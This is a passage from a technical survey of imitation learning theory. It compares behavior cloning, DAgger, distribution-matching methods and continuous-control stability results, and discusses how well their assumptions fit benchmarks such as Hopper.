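Between them lies what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot represent the expert exactly, but it visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Its error rate in its own states is therefore at most Cε, and the chain argument gives BC a gap of at most

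min{μHCε, H²ε}.

For 100 steps, ε = 0.001 and μ = 2, the bound is two points when C = 10. Once C exceeds 50, the second term is smaller, so coverage no longer improves the bound.

Their method, ALICE, removes the factor C by using a simulator, without querying the expert further. It runs the learner in the simulator to find which states the learner reaches, then gives more weight to recorded states that the learner visits more often than the expert does. The gap is at most μH(ε + γ), where γ is the error in these weights.

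No reweighting helps in an RBAS MDP, because the expert never visits the bad state and C is infinite if the learner can err before the last step. The same is true for any positive margin. ALICE therefore requires the expert to have visited the states that mistakes lead to, whereas the scoring rule requires the expert to have avoided them.

FAIL, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2019, matches the distribution of next states, so it doesn't need C to be finite. Instead, it requires one-step recoverability, which means that from any distribution of states the learner is in, some policy must bring it close to the expert's distribution in one step. This resembles the return form of the transition assumption, except that the action that leads back need not be the expert's. Spencer and colleagues say this requirement is often very strong, and an RBAS MDP violates it because no action leads out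 of the bad state.

Spencer and colleagues also tested BC on common benchmarks with 25 expert trajectories. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with 5,496. On Ant it scored 3,353, compared with 4,186, and results varied widely between runs. They conclude that these tasks belong to the easy regime. Xu and colleagues had based the RBAS assumption on robots of this kind, which earn no reward after a fall. Both can be right, because unrecoverable mistakes have little effect on the average score if the learner rarely makes them.

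### One policy for every step

How much data does BC need in the easy regime? Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the familiar H² often comes from letting the policy change at every step. They assume that the learner has a finite class Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. BC with log loss picks the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − p its gap is at most

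8R log(2|Π|/p) / N,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can give. For fixed R and Π, the bound does not depend on the horizon. If every step can earn up to one point, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H.

The proof counts whole trajectories instead of single steps. It is simplest when all the candidates are deterministic. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere along a fraction x of the expert's trajectories. It fits all N recordings with probability (1−x)^N, which is at most e^(−xN). Adding up these probabilities over the |Π| candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, every candidate that fits the recordings has

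x ≤ log(|Π|/p) / N.

On trajectories without disagreements, the learner does exactly what the expert does. It can lose reward only on the remaining fraction x of trajectories, and at most R on each, so the reward gap is at most Rx.

The older analysis bounds the average error rate per step by the same quantity, x, and then multiplies it by RH. The bound and the multiplication can each be tight, but not in the same problem. The error rate reaches x only if the learner is wrong at every step of the trajectories on which it disagrees with the expert, while multiplying by RH is accurate only if the learner is wrong at just one step of each.

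In this simple case, choosing any candidate that makes no errors on the recordings works as well as minimising log loss. Log loss is more robust when training is imperfect, and it handles experts who randomise.

The bound can still depend on the horizon through the number of candidate policies. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies that ignore the step, so log|Π| is |S| log|A|. If the policy may change at each step, log|Π| is H times as large. In the earlier example of 1,000 states and a million recordings, with two actions and p = 0.05, the bound Rx over 100 steps is about 0.07 points if the policy ignores the step and 6.9 points if it may change at each step. Over 200 steps, the bounds are 0.14 and 27.7 points. The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues is for policies that may change at each step, so the two results are consistent.

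Suppose that, in the earlier MDP with twelve states and 99 recordings, the learner knows that the expert's action in a state is the same at every step. It can then pool all 9,900 recorded steps. Each light state occurs in them about 99 times, so BC loses almost nothing. The same knowledge would remove nearly all of BC's loss in the experiment with 19 good states, because one recording of 1,000 steps almost certainly visits them all. The large advantage of the scoring rule over BC in these examples therefore depends on treating the steps separately.

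Sharing a policy across steps helps less if the recordings keep revisiting the same few states. For example, when the states are isolated and absorbing, even a long recording shows the expert's action in only one state.

Foster and colleagues point out that, unlike the result of Xu and colleagues, theirs applies to all MDPs, not only RBAS MDPs, and does not require knowing the transitions. But the two results use different reward scales. When each step can earn up to one point, TV-AIL loses at most about one point in an RBAS MDP, whereas the bound for log-loss BC grows in proportion to H.

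The comparison with DAgger changes too. Let L be the logarithm of the number of candidate policies for a single step. When the reward per step is at most one point, the bounds of Foster and colleagues scale as follows, apart from logarithmic factors.

| Policy | BC with log loss | DAgger with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared across steps | HL/N | μHL/N |
| Separate for each step | H²L/N | μHL/N |

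When the learner has a separate policy for each step, having the expert label the states the learner visits replaces a factor of H in the error bound with μ. DAgger's bound is better than BC's for a policy shared across steps only if μ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues consider the shared case more relevant because most practical systems use one neural network for all steps.

They also prove that no other interactive method can do better across all policy classes. For every N and H, there is an MDP with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1 on which any learner has an expected gap of order H/N. This holds even if the learner knows the transitions and can query the expert during all N episodes.

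The isolated absorbing states of Rajaraman and colleagues show why. If none of the N episodes starts in a rare state, the learner cannot query the expert there, and it may repeat a wrong guess at all H steps. The constant μ limits the loss from each mistake, but not how often the learner repeats it.

If the expert randomises, the gap of log-loss BC shrinks only as 1/√N. The number of recordings it needs can then grow with H², even with a shared policy, and querying the expert doesn't avoid this in general. Recoverability does help BC itself in this case. Let μ̃ be the largest difference, in either direction, that one action can make to the expected reward if the expert takes over afterwards. If μ̃ stays constant as H grows, the number of recordings BC needs grows only linearly with H.

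In experiments with horizons from 50 to 500, BC's loss relative to the expert's reward hardly changed on Walker2d and fell slightly on the Atari game Beamrider. It rose with the horizon on a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this rise to the task itself, because longer strings require a more complicated policy.

### What labels can still add

Asking the expert can still help despite these results, because one well-chosen question can be as informative as many recordings. Foster and colleagues add a state to their hard MDP in which the expert's action reveals which of the two candidate policies it follows. The expert never visits this state, so it doesn't appear in the recordings, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner to it. A learner that deliberately visits the state and asks the expert what to do there can identify the expert's policy within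 a few episodes.

Another benefit appears when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (July 2026) assumes only that the learner has a class 𝒬 of functions that includes the expert's value function Q^E. This can be much easier to satisfy than the requirement that the learner represent the expert's policy. For example, an expert may choose between equally good actions in an intricate way, which makes its policy complicated but leaves its value function simple. SPOIL makes a stronger assumption, which also concerns the value functions of other policies.

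The paper's algorithm, OVI, learns one step at a time, like forward training. At step h it runs the policy learned so far and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches. It then alternates the same two updates as SPOIL, with functions from 𝒬. Because the policies for the earlier steps are already fixed, the distribution of states at step h doesn't move while OVI is learning. To bring the gap below ε, it needs on the order of

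H⁵R⁴ log|A| log|𝒬| / ε⁴

queries, ignoring other logarithmic factors. The complexity of the expert's policy doesn't appear, but the dependence on the horizon is steep. With up to one point per step, the number of queries grows as H⁹.

Without queries, the same assumption is not enough. In the paper's family of MDPs with bypassed states, learning from recordings alone requires on the order of |S|/ε of them, even though 𝒬 contains only two functions. The recordings don't show which function is correct, but OVI can determine this from one query in a bypassed state.

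In a second construction, with three states, learners that choose actions only by their estimated value fail however many recordings they have. Two actions in the first state are equally good, but the expert always takes the same one. Such a learner splits its choices between them and often reaches a state that the expert never visits, where the recordings don't show what to do. Its expected loss is at least a quarter of a point. BC needs only one recording here, because the start, the transitions and the expert are all deterministic. The expert would lose nothing by making the first deviation, so μ doesn't reflect the danger.

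Knowing the rewards cannot replace knowing Q^E. In some two-step MDPs, a learner that has the exact reward function and can query the expert still needs on the order of |S|/ε rounds of interaction, because it can't tell from the rewards which actions lead to the valuable states.

The experiments used four standard control tasks and an expert network with two layers of 64 neurons. BC and DAgger did well when the learner's network was the same size and got worse as it shrank. A simplified version of OVI still performed well with two neurons per layer. The paper also proves that SPOIL can succeed without queries when the class contains only Q^E, provided the expert is optimal and its recordings cover the state space well enough. According to the paper, such coverage is not easy to obtain in practice.

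## What is the counterpart in continuous control?

Most of the arguments so far assume the learner can return to a recorded state exactly. A robot's joint angles and speeds are real numbers that practically never take the same values twice. If the starting state has a continuous distribution, the learner starts in a recorded state with probability zero, so the missing mass at step 1 is 1 however many recordings it has.

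The expert-reachable set doesn't help either. Taken literally, it is empty, because each single state has probability zero. Including every state that the expert comes arbitrarily close to often makes the set too small or too large to be useful. If the expert always starts in the same state and nothing is random, the set contains one state per step. Any action that changes the next state then leaves the set, even if it puts the arm only a hundredth of a millimetre off and does no harm. If the expert's starting states vary widely, the set can fill the whole workspace, so no small mistake leaves it.

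Real-valued actions cause a similar problem. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that estimates a function with slope at most 1 from N exact samples. Its error can be as small as 1/N, but in the worst case it almost never predicts a new value exactly. Foster and colleagues' bound depends on the fraction of trajectories on which the learner disagrees with the expert. Here that fraction can be 1, so the bound allows the learner to earn no reward.

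Control theorists therefore use distance from the expert's trajectory instead of membership of a set. They ask how far apart the learner and the expert end up if both start in the same state. If a small change in state or action changes the reward only slightly, a small distance also means a small imitation gap.

### Incremental stability

Let the state x be a list of real numbers that changes according to x_{h+1} = f(x_h, u_h), where u_h is the action. In a scalar example,

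x_{h+1} = 1.2x_h + u_h,

and the expert tries to keep x at zero by choosing u_h = −0.3x_h. Without the expert, any deviation from zero grows by 20 per cent per step. With the expert, it shrinks by 10 per cent, because 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Engineers call the system without feedback open-loop and the system with feedback closed-loop, so this one is unstable in open loop and stable in closed loop.

Suppose a learner copies the expert except for an error of 0.01 in every action. Its deviation e follows e_{h+1} = 0.9e_h + 0.01. This approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 and never exceeds it, however long the episode is. With a closed-loop factor of 1.1, the same error gives a deviation of

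0.01 × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/0.1 ≈ 11.6

after 50 steps, and about 1,378 after 100. In finite MDPs, the worst-case loss only quadruples when the episode length doubles.

A closed-loop system is incrementally stable if two trajectories under the same controller stay close or converge. Incremental input-to-state stability also covers disturbances. Let one trajectory start in x_1 and follow the controller with a disturbance Δ_k added to each action, and let another start in x'_1 and follow it undisturbed. The condition is

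‖x_h − x'_h‖ ≤ β(‖x_1 − x'_1‖, h) + γ(max_k ‖Δ_k‖).

The function β increases with the initial distance and decreases over time, and γ increases from γ(0) = 0. In the example with factor 0.9, β is the initial distance times 0.9^(h−1), and γ(r) = 10r. The exponential version of the condition requires the effect of an initial difference or a disturbance to fade at least as fast as Cλ^h, for some C ≥ 1 and λ < 1.

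To apply this to imitation, one treats the learner as an expert with disturbed actions, where the disturbance is

Δ_h = π(x_h) − π^E(x_h).

If every disturbance is at most 0.01 in the scalar example, the learner stays within 0.1 of the expert.

The β term describes how an expert placed slightly off its usual route returns to it. This resembles the return form of the transition assumption, except that the return is gradual and the learner may never reach the route exactly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes incremental stability as the continuous analogue of recoverability.

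But the condition doesn't compare the expert's action with the alternatives. In the scalar example, u = −1.2x returns the state to zero in one step, while the expert's u = −0.3x takes many, so a learner that looked for the fastest return would not find the expert's action. Stability limits the damage from errors but, unlike the RBAS assumption, doesn't help a learner work out which action is right.

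### Guarantees for imitating a stable expert

Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, asked how the amount of data depends on the expert's stability. They use a condition called incremental gain stability, which compares sums over a whole trajectory. For two trajectories from the same start, with deviations and disturbances no larger than 1, it amounts to

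Σ_h ‖x_h − x'_h‖^a ≤ c Σ_h ‖Δ_h‖,

where c is a constant and a ≥ 1. If a = 1, the total deviation is at most proportional to the total disturbance. A larger a allows a weaker pull towards the expert's trajectory when the deviation is small.

One of their examples is

x_{h+1} = x_h − ηx_h|x_h|^p/(1 + |x_h|^p) + ηu_h,

where η is a small step size and a = 1 + p. Take p = 1. A constant disturbance of 0.01 then causes a deviation that settles at about 0.105, and a disturbance of 0.0001 one that settles at about 0.01. Making the action errors a hundred times smaller reduces the deviation only about tenfold.

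The guarantee for BC reflects this. Let q be the effective number of parameters in the learner's policy. To keep the total action error along the learner's own trajectory below ε, it is enough to have on the order of

q · H^(2a(1−1/a²)) / ε^(2a)

recordings. For a = 1 this is q/ε², which does not depend on the episode length. For a = 2 it is qH³/ε⁴. In the family of examples above, the requirement grows more slowly than H only if p is below about 0.28. Tu and colleagues also analysed a method similar to DAgger, and its bound is likewise independent of H when a = 1.

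The result assumes that the learner knows f and that the learner's policy satisfies the same stability condition as the expert's. The second requirement is hard to enforce in practice. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TaSIL* that Tu and colleagues' implementation relies on heuristics to enforce it.

TaSIL (Taylor Series Imitation Learning) requires stability only of the expert. If the learner's action differs from the expert's by at most γ⁻¹(ε) everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the expert's trajectory, the learner never leaves the tube. While the learner is inside, these differences act as disturbances of at most γ⁻¹(ε), which cannot push it further than ε from the expert. In the scalar example, staying within 0.1 of the expert requires the actions to match within 0.01 throughout the tube.

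Recordings cover only the centre of the tube, so how far the learner's actions differ from the expert's elsewhere depends on how quickly the two policies change with the state. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that accurate BC is enough if γ shrinks faster than in proportion to the disturbance, as γ(r) = r² does. The result doesn't cover the scalar example, because such a γ requires the system to suppress small errors almost completely, which an ordinary linear system does not do.

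TaSIL therefore also matches the derivatives of the two policies along the expert's trajectory. The scalar example shows why this helps. The expert's feedback has a slope of −0.3. If the learner's slope is off by less than 0.1, the closed-loop factor stays below 1 and deviations still shrink, but at a slope of −0.2 the factor is 1 and they no longer do. If the expert is less robust, the learner may need to match higher derivatives too.

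In experiments on simulated robots, derivative matching significantly improved BC, DAgger and DART (a method that adds noise to the expert's actions) on tasks where BC failed. But ordinary recordings don't contain derivatives. If the expert is a program, the learner can ask for its action in slightly shifted states and estimate the derivatives from the differences. This is much harder with a human driver. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps the expert-stability assumption, for disturbances up to a fixed size, and extends TaSIL with safety and robustness to distribution shift.

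*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), by Adam Block and colleagues, gets the stabilising feedback from a separate procedure instead of the demonstrations. For the training trajectories, this procedure supplies low-level controllers that keep the robot near the intended path. The learner predicts these controllers together with sequences of expert actions, so it doesn't have to infer from the recordings how to respond to a deviation. In the scalar example, a prediction might be "aim for position y and correct by −0.3 times the distance from y". The guarantee assumes that such a procedure exists, and the method also adds noise to the data.

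The bound uses the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of actions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Small differences between actions therefore count as small errors, and the expert can choose at random between several strategies. The bound's constants grow only polynomially with quantities that describe the stability of the low-level controllers. Many robots already have such a controller, which turns a commanded hand position into motor signals.

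### Why the expert's stability does not carry over

A learner can match a stable expert's recorded actions exactly and still be unstable. Suppose that in the scalar example every episode starts at zero. The expert stays there, so every recording shows x = 0 and u = 0. A learner with u = −0.1x fits these recordings perfectly, but its closed-loop factor is 1.1, so any small deviation from zero grows exponentially.

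The expert's stability doesn't prevent this, because it only limits the effect of disturbances of a given size, and this learner's disturbance, 0.2x, grows with its deviation. Since γ(r) = 10r, the condition only limits the deviation to twice its largest earlier value, which allows it to keep growing.

The system in this example is unstable without feedback, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that exponential growth can occur even if the system is stable both with and without the expert. Their proof uses two systems, each with two coordinates, y and z, and two action components, u and v. With one choice of their free parameter, the systems are as follows.

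| | Next y | Next z | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.2y + 0.3z + u | −0.3y + 0.6z + v | −1.2y − 0.3z | 0.3y |
| System 2 | −0.95y + 0.3z + u | 0.6z + v | 0.95y − 0.3z | 0 |

If both action components are zero, deviations decay to zero in either system. Each expert sends y to zero in one step and shrinks z by 40 per cent per step. In the recordings from this part of the state space, y is zero, so both experts choose u = −0.3z and v = 0. The recordings are therefore identical, and the learner cannot tell from them which system it is in.

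If a learner copies this behaviour and responds to a nonzero y with u = ky − 0.3z, the next y is (1.2 + k)y in system 1 and (k − 0.95)y in system 2. Deviations shrink only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, so no value of k works for both. With the best compromise, k = −0.125, the size of y grows by a factor of 1.075 per step in both systems, or about 37-fold over 50 steps.

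Copying the expert causes the instability. In system 1, y would grow by 20 per cent per step without its interaction with z, which keeps the open-loop system stable. The expert's −0.3z term cancels the influence of z on y, but the expert compensates with the right feedback on y. A learner that copies only the visible part, −0.3z, removes the stabilising interaction without adding that feedback. Applying no control would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

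The full construction must also make the learner leave y = 0. Half of the episodes start in another region, where the next y is g(x) − u for some unknown curved function g. The expert chooses u = g(x), which makes the next y exactly zero. The learner has to estimate g from the recordings, so its next y is slightly off zero. Its error is of order ε_N = N^(−s/k), where k is now the number of inputs to g and s measures how smooth g is. The function g has to be curved because a learner could recover a linear one exactly from a few noise-free examples.

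For this family of problems, some learner can keep its action error in the expert's states at order ε_N. But any learner that uses only recordings and returns a "simple" policy has, on some system in the family, an expected extra cost of at least order

min{1.05^H · ε_N, 1/(ML²)}.

Here L limits how fast the learner's average action may change with the state, and M limits how sharply it may curve. If s equals the number of inputs, ε_N is 1/N. Ignoring constants, 1.05^H · ε_N reaches 1 after about 189 steps with N = 10,000 recordings. Ten times as many recordings delay this by only 47 steps.

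A small recoverability constant would not prevent this, because these experts correct any deviation in y at once. The stability of the learner's own closed loop matters instead. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if this loop satisfies the exponential condition with constants C and λ, the learner's extra cost is at most C(2+L)/(1−λ) times its total action error in the expert's states. A learner that knew f could restrict itself to policies that stabilise the system, although finding one might be computationally hard. So knowing the dynamics helps here, as it does in RBAS MDPs, but the learner uses them to check its own stability instead of to identify the expert's action.

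### Which learners escape

The lower bound depends on the policy the learner returns, not on how the policy was trained, so it covers BC, inverse reinforcement learning without practice, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the costs. In the theorem, a simple policy depends only on the current state, has a smooth average action, and adds the same kind of noise in every state. Policies without these restrictions can avoid the lower bound in this particular construction.

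Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a scalar system whose next state is either 1.1y + u or −1.1y + u, but the learner doesn't know which. Any smooth deterministic policy fails for one of the two signs. But a policy that alternates between u = −1.1y and u = 1.1y reaches zero within two steps. Starting from 0.01, it goes either straight to zero or to −0.022 and then to zero. A learner with memory can instead work out the sign from the first transition.

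Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of the time, since each step has an even chance of removing the deviation, but the rare episodes with several wrong guesses in a row go badly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound on the original construction for a broad class of smooth random policies. Under this bound, the error in long episodes still decreases more slowly with extra data than the action error in the expert's states does.

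In experiments on the hard construction, BC's execution error rose during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. Diffusion policies, which can represent complicated distributions of actions, did better, and they improved further when they executed several actions in a row without observing the state in between. Random actions gave larger errors at first but eventually outperformed the learned policies, because the open-loop system is stable.

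If the open-loop system may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems on which every learner with only recordings has an expected extra cost of at least order min{2^H · ε_N, 1}, even if its policy uses memory or is non-smooth. The expert stabilises the system, but the recordings do not show how. The construction requires the number of state coordinates to grow at least in proportion to log H.

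The remaining option is to change the data. If the expert's states at each step after the first are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line, the recordings include the expert's responses on either side of its usual route. BC's bound then grows only polynomially with H rather than exponentially, even in open-loop unstable systems.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues turn two of these escapes into general methods. One is action chunking, in which the learner observes the state, predicts the next ℓ actions and executes all of them before observing the state again. Their theorem requires the open-loop system to satisfy the exponential stability condition. The learner's chunks must also come from a policy and a model of the system that are stable together, though the model need not be accurate.

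Two chunks planned from slightly different states start with different actions, but the actions converge because the policy is stable in the model. The effect of the early differences then fades because the real system is stable in open loop. If the chunks are long enough, the two trajectories end closer together than they started. The total squared deviation from the expert, capped at 1 per step, is then at most a constant times the squared action error on the demonstrations, however long the episode is.

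A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how long a chunk might have to be. Suppose deviations shrink by a factor λ per step both in the model and in the real system without feedback, and a deviation of one unit changes the planned action by at most one unit. After ℓ steps, the initial deviation has grown or shrunk by at most

λ^ℓ + ℓλ^(ℓ−1).

This is below 1 from three steps onwards for λ = 0.5, and from 35 steps onwards for λ = 0.9. A learner that predicts many actions but executes only the first doesn't get this protection, because it returns to feedback at every step.

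The experiments are consistent with this. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 expert trajectories, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of predicted actions mattered less. A low-level controller that tracks the commanded hand position makes this task stable in open loop. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking performed very badly. Experiments in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) suggest that compounding errors may not fully explain the benefits of chunking.

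For open-loop unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues disturb the expert instead. In some demonstrations, they add random noise to each action before executing it, but record the action the expert intended. In the scalar example, noise moves the expert to states such as 0.05 and −0.04, where its intended actions are −0.015 and 0.012. These state-action pairs reveal the slope of −0.3, which recordings at zero do not, so there is no need to ask the expert for derivatives.

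The noise doesn't have to explore every direction. A learner's mistakes affect the state through its actions, as the noise does, so the noise moves the system furthest in the directions where mistakes would also grow most. If the expert's closed loop is exponentially stable and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the total squared deviation is at most of order

(H/σ²) · J,

where σ is the size of the noise and J is the learner's squared action error on an equal mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations. The noise can be fairly large, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are. The clean demonstrations are necessary because noise shifts the expert away from its normal trajectory. With only noisy ones, some error can remain even if the learner fits the data well.

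On HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, although it collected all its data at once, without observing the learner. Larger noise helped, within limits. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance at a noise level of about 0.4 per action component, where each component ranges from −1 to 1. On Humanoid, noise injection was more reliable than either iterative method.

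The method depends on the expert still performing well when noise is added to its actions. Zhang and colleagues caution that it may not suit robots that do highly dexterous work, and their theorem doesn't cover systems whose behaviour changes abruptly. In an RBAS MDP, a single disturbed action could send the expert to a bad state, and the rest of the recording would contain no examples of how to act in a good state.

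## How plausible are these assumptions in real tasks?

A single disturbed action has permanent consequences more often in some tasks than in others. Xu and colleagues proposed the RBAS assumption with simulated walking robots and Atari games in mind. On one of these robots, BC and distribution matching behave much as the theory predicts. But several of the assumption's clauses don't hold for that robot, and they fit many other tasks even less well.

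### One recording of a hopping robot

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. It earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Xu and colleagues trained an expert on it by reinforcement learning, recorded the expert, and compared BC with TV-AIL. Neither method is given the rewards, but TV-AIL runs the robot in the simulator because it isn't given the robot's transitions. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the imitation gap over five runs, using one recording.

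| Steps per episode | Expert's reward | Gap of BC | Gap of TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 2.56 ± 5.50 | 15.86 ± 14.60 |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 ± 254 | −6 ± 22 |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 ± 139 | 33 ± 36 |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 ± 116 | −32 ± 119 |

With 1,000 steps, BC lost 79 per cent of the expert's reward and TV-AIL lost about 1 per cent. BC improved only slowly with more recordings, and with ten recordings its gap to the expert was still 1,397 points, compared with 7 for TV-AIL. Where the gap is negative, the learner outscored the expert by less than one standard deviation.

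At 100 steps BC had the smaller gap, although the difference is no larger than the spread between runs. This row is hard to reconcile with the RBAS assumption. BC lost about 1 per cent on Hopper, whereas on the MDP with 19 good states it lost 98.89 of 100 points after one recording, because its first wrong action was fatal. BC's real-valued actions almost never equal the expert's exactly, so the Hopper robot must have survived a long series of slightly wrong actions.

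BC's gap grows with episode length, but not only because errors have more time to compound. Subtracting the gap from the expert's reward shows that BC earned about 962 points in 500 steps, 659 in 1,000 and 256 in 2,000. The same policy shouldn't earn less in a longer episode, since a robot that falls keeps the points it already has. The policies trained for longer episodes must have been worse.

### Which clauses fit the robot?

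Absorption fits Hopper best, but only because the simulator ends the episode when the robot falls, which works like entering a state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave. A real robot might be able to stand up again. Absorption fits Pong less well, because a missed ball gives the opponent one point and play continues until one side has 21. For much of that time the ball is far from the paddle, so a player who moves the wrong way can still correct the mistake.

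The clause about wrong actions is false as literally stated, as the 100-step result shows. A more plausible version concerns sustained errors, since a robot that keeps pushing off badly eventually falls, while the expert doesn't. The line between good and bad states is also blurred. A robot that has tilted too far to save itself may take several more steps to hit the ground. It still earns reward during those steps, so its state is not yet bad by the assumption's definition, but even the expert's action can't keep it among the good states.

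The least realistic clause is the one that lets the expert's action lead from any good state to any other in one step. A robot in mid-air cannot be crouching on the ground a moment later. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) points out that many popular benchmarks, including MuJoCo (the simulator behind Hopper), have deterministic transitions. If each action leads to exactly one next state, the clause can hold only if there is a single good state.

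This matters because the clause makes one recording informative about every unrecorded state and supports the guarantee for practical training, which only finds a policy close to the best match. Xu and colleagues show that if the policy's matching loss is within ε of the minimum, the extra loss of reward is at most a multiple of ε/c. Here c is the smallest probability of getting from one good state to another between any two steps, if the learner begins with the expert's action and then follows its own policy. With 19 equally likely good states and the expert's policy, c is 1/19. With deterministic transitions and more than one good state, c is zero, so there is no guarantee.

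TV-AIL's success on Hopper therefore needs further explanation. On robots, TV-AIL trains a neural network to supply the learner's reward, and this network may also reward states near the recorded ones, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The learner would then never have to reach a recorded state exactly. The expert's stability may also help by drawing nearby trajectories together.

### Rewards for staying upright

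Practical matching methods use a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to maximise a reward that rises with D. A common choice is −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this reward favours long episodes whatever the discriminator has learned, because the learner receives no reward after an episode ends.

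They demonstrated this on Hopper with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and action, so the learner received the same positive reward at every step. It used no demonstrations but still scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score. This is more than BC scored with one recording in the 1,000-step experiment of Xu and colleagues, although the two experiments are not directly comparable.

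A learner that only tries not to fall can earn about a third of the reward. To earn the rest, it has to distinguish the expert's hop from slower ways of staying upright. The bad absorbing state doesn't help it make this distinction, because none of these ways of moving leads to that state. When several safe actions earn different rewards, as they do here, matching can lose more reward as episodes get longer.

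The bias towards survival may have helped earlier matching methods on robots that can fall, but it is a less likely explanation for TV-AIL's result. TV-AIL's reward can be negative as well as positive, and Xu and colleagues built TV-AIL on the code of Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which Kostrikov and colleagues designed to remove the bias. When an episode ends, DAC moves the agent to an added state that it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for this state as well. On Hopper, a fall then becomes a move to an absorbing state that a competent expert avoids, as the RBAS assumption describes.

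Allowing negative rewards is not enough without the added state. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. The learner can then accumulate less negative reward by ending the episode early, which it does on Hopper by falling.

In other tasks, the absorbing state is the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal state. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner can instead go back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. If the discriminator is optimal for this learner, D is 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is about 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the learner is rewarded more for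 repeating part of the task than for finishing it directly.

The same problem appeared when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push it next to another. With 600 human demonstrations, matching with the positive reward and no added state failed completely, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes both forms of the bias and notes a drawback of the remedy, which is that researchers have to modify the environment to include the extra state.

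These tasks are nearly the opposite of Hopper with respect to the transition assumptions. A wrong action delays the absorbing state instead of leading to it, and the learner can often try again.

### Complete and incomplete recordings

BC's results on simulated robots also depend on how researchers prepare the expert trajectories. Following earlier work, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every 20th step of each trajectory to make imitation harder. They note that BC is competitive with GAIL, an influential matching method from 2016, when trained on full trajectories.

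In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), who also introduced the RBAS assumption in another paper, tested BC on complete trajectories. With a single complete trajectory and a small penalty on large network weights, BC nearly matched the expert on simulated robots. Without the penalty, it did well early in training and then got worse as it overfitted.

Li and colleagues attribute this success to nearly deterministic transitions and a narrow range of starting states. In a finite MDP with deterministic transitions, BC can replay any recording that starts in the same state as the current episode, as in the analysis of ILID, so its expected gap grows only linearly with H. If every episode also starts in the same state, one recording is enough to remove the gap.

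A simple example, which does not come from either paper, shows why missing steps can hurt BC much more than matching. Suppose that nothing is random, every episode starts in the same state, and there are two actions, and the wrong one always leads to a bad state that the learner can never leave. With a complete recording, BC copies the expert perfectly. If the recording contains only every 20th step, BC has to guess the 19 actions between one recorded state and the next. It gets all 19 right with probability 1/2¹⁹, or about one in 524,000. A learner that knows the transitions can work out the only sequence of actions that leads to the next recorded state.

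Behavioral cloning (BC) more often has to choose actions without expert data when transitions are random, starting states vary or steps are missing from the demonstrations. The absorbing bad state does not affect how often this happens. On Hopper, a fall loses a lot of reward, but BC rarely has to act without expert data if the demonstrations include every step.

It is less clear why BC did so badly in the 1,000-step experiment of Xu and colleagues. Steps missing from the recording may explain it, and so may training without a weight penalty. But the 100-step result suggests that steps were not dropped at the usual rate. If they had been, the recording would contain only five state-action pairs, and BC could hardly come within 1 per cent of the expert with so few.

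Li and colleagues also show that matching has no built-in advantage over BC. If there is one recording, and the learner must choose uniformly among all actions in unrecorded states because it knows nothing about them, then BC's policy has the smallest total absolute difference from the recorded frequencies. This suggests that TV-AIL does better than BC on Hopper because it learns from practice where actions lead. In online experiments with ten incomplete trajectories, practice helped DAC but not ValueDice, another matching method. Li and colleagues attribute ValueDice's lack of improvement to unstable training.

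BC doesn't succeed on every simulated robot; it did very badly on Humanoid in the MB-AIL experiments. Li and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include random transitions and more varied starting states. Such benchmarks would also test the RBAS argument better, because the learner would more often face states that aren't in the recordings.

### Demonstrations that follow a hidden plan

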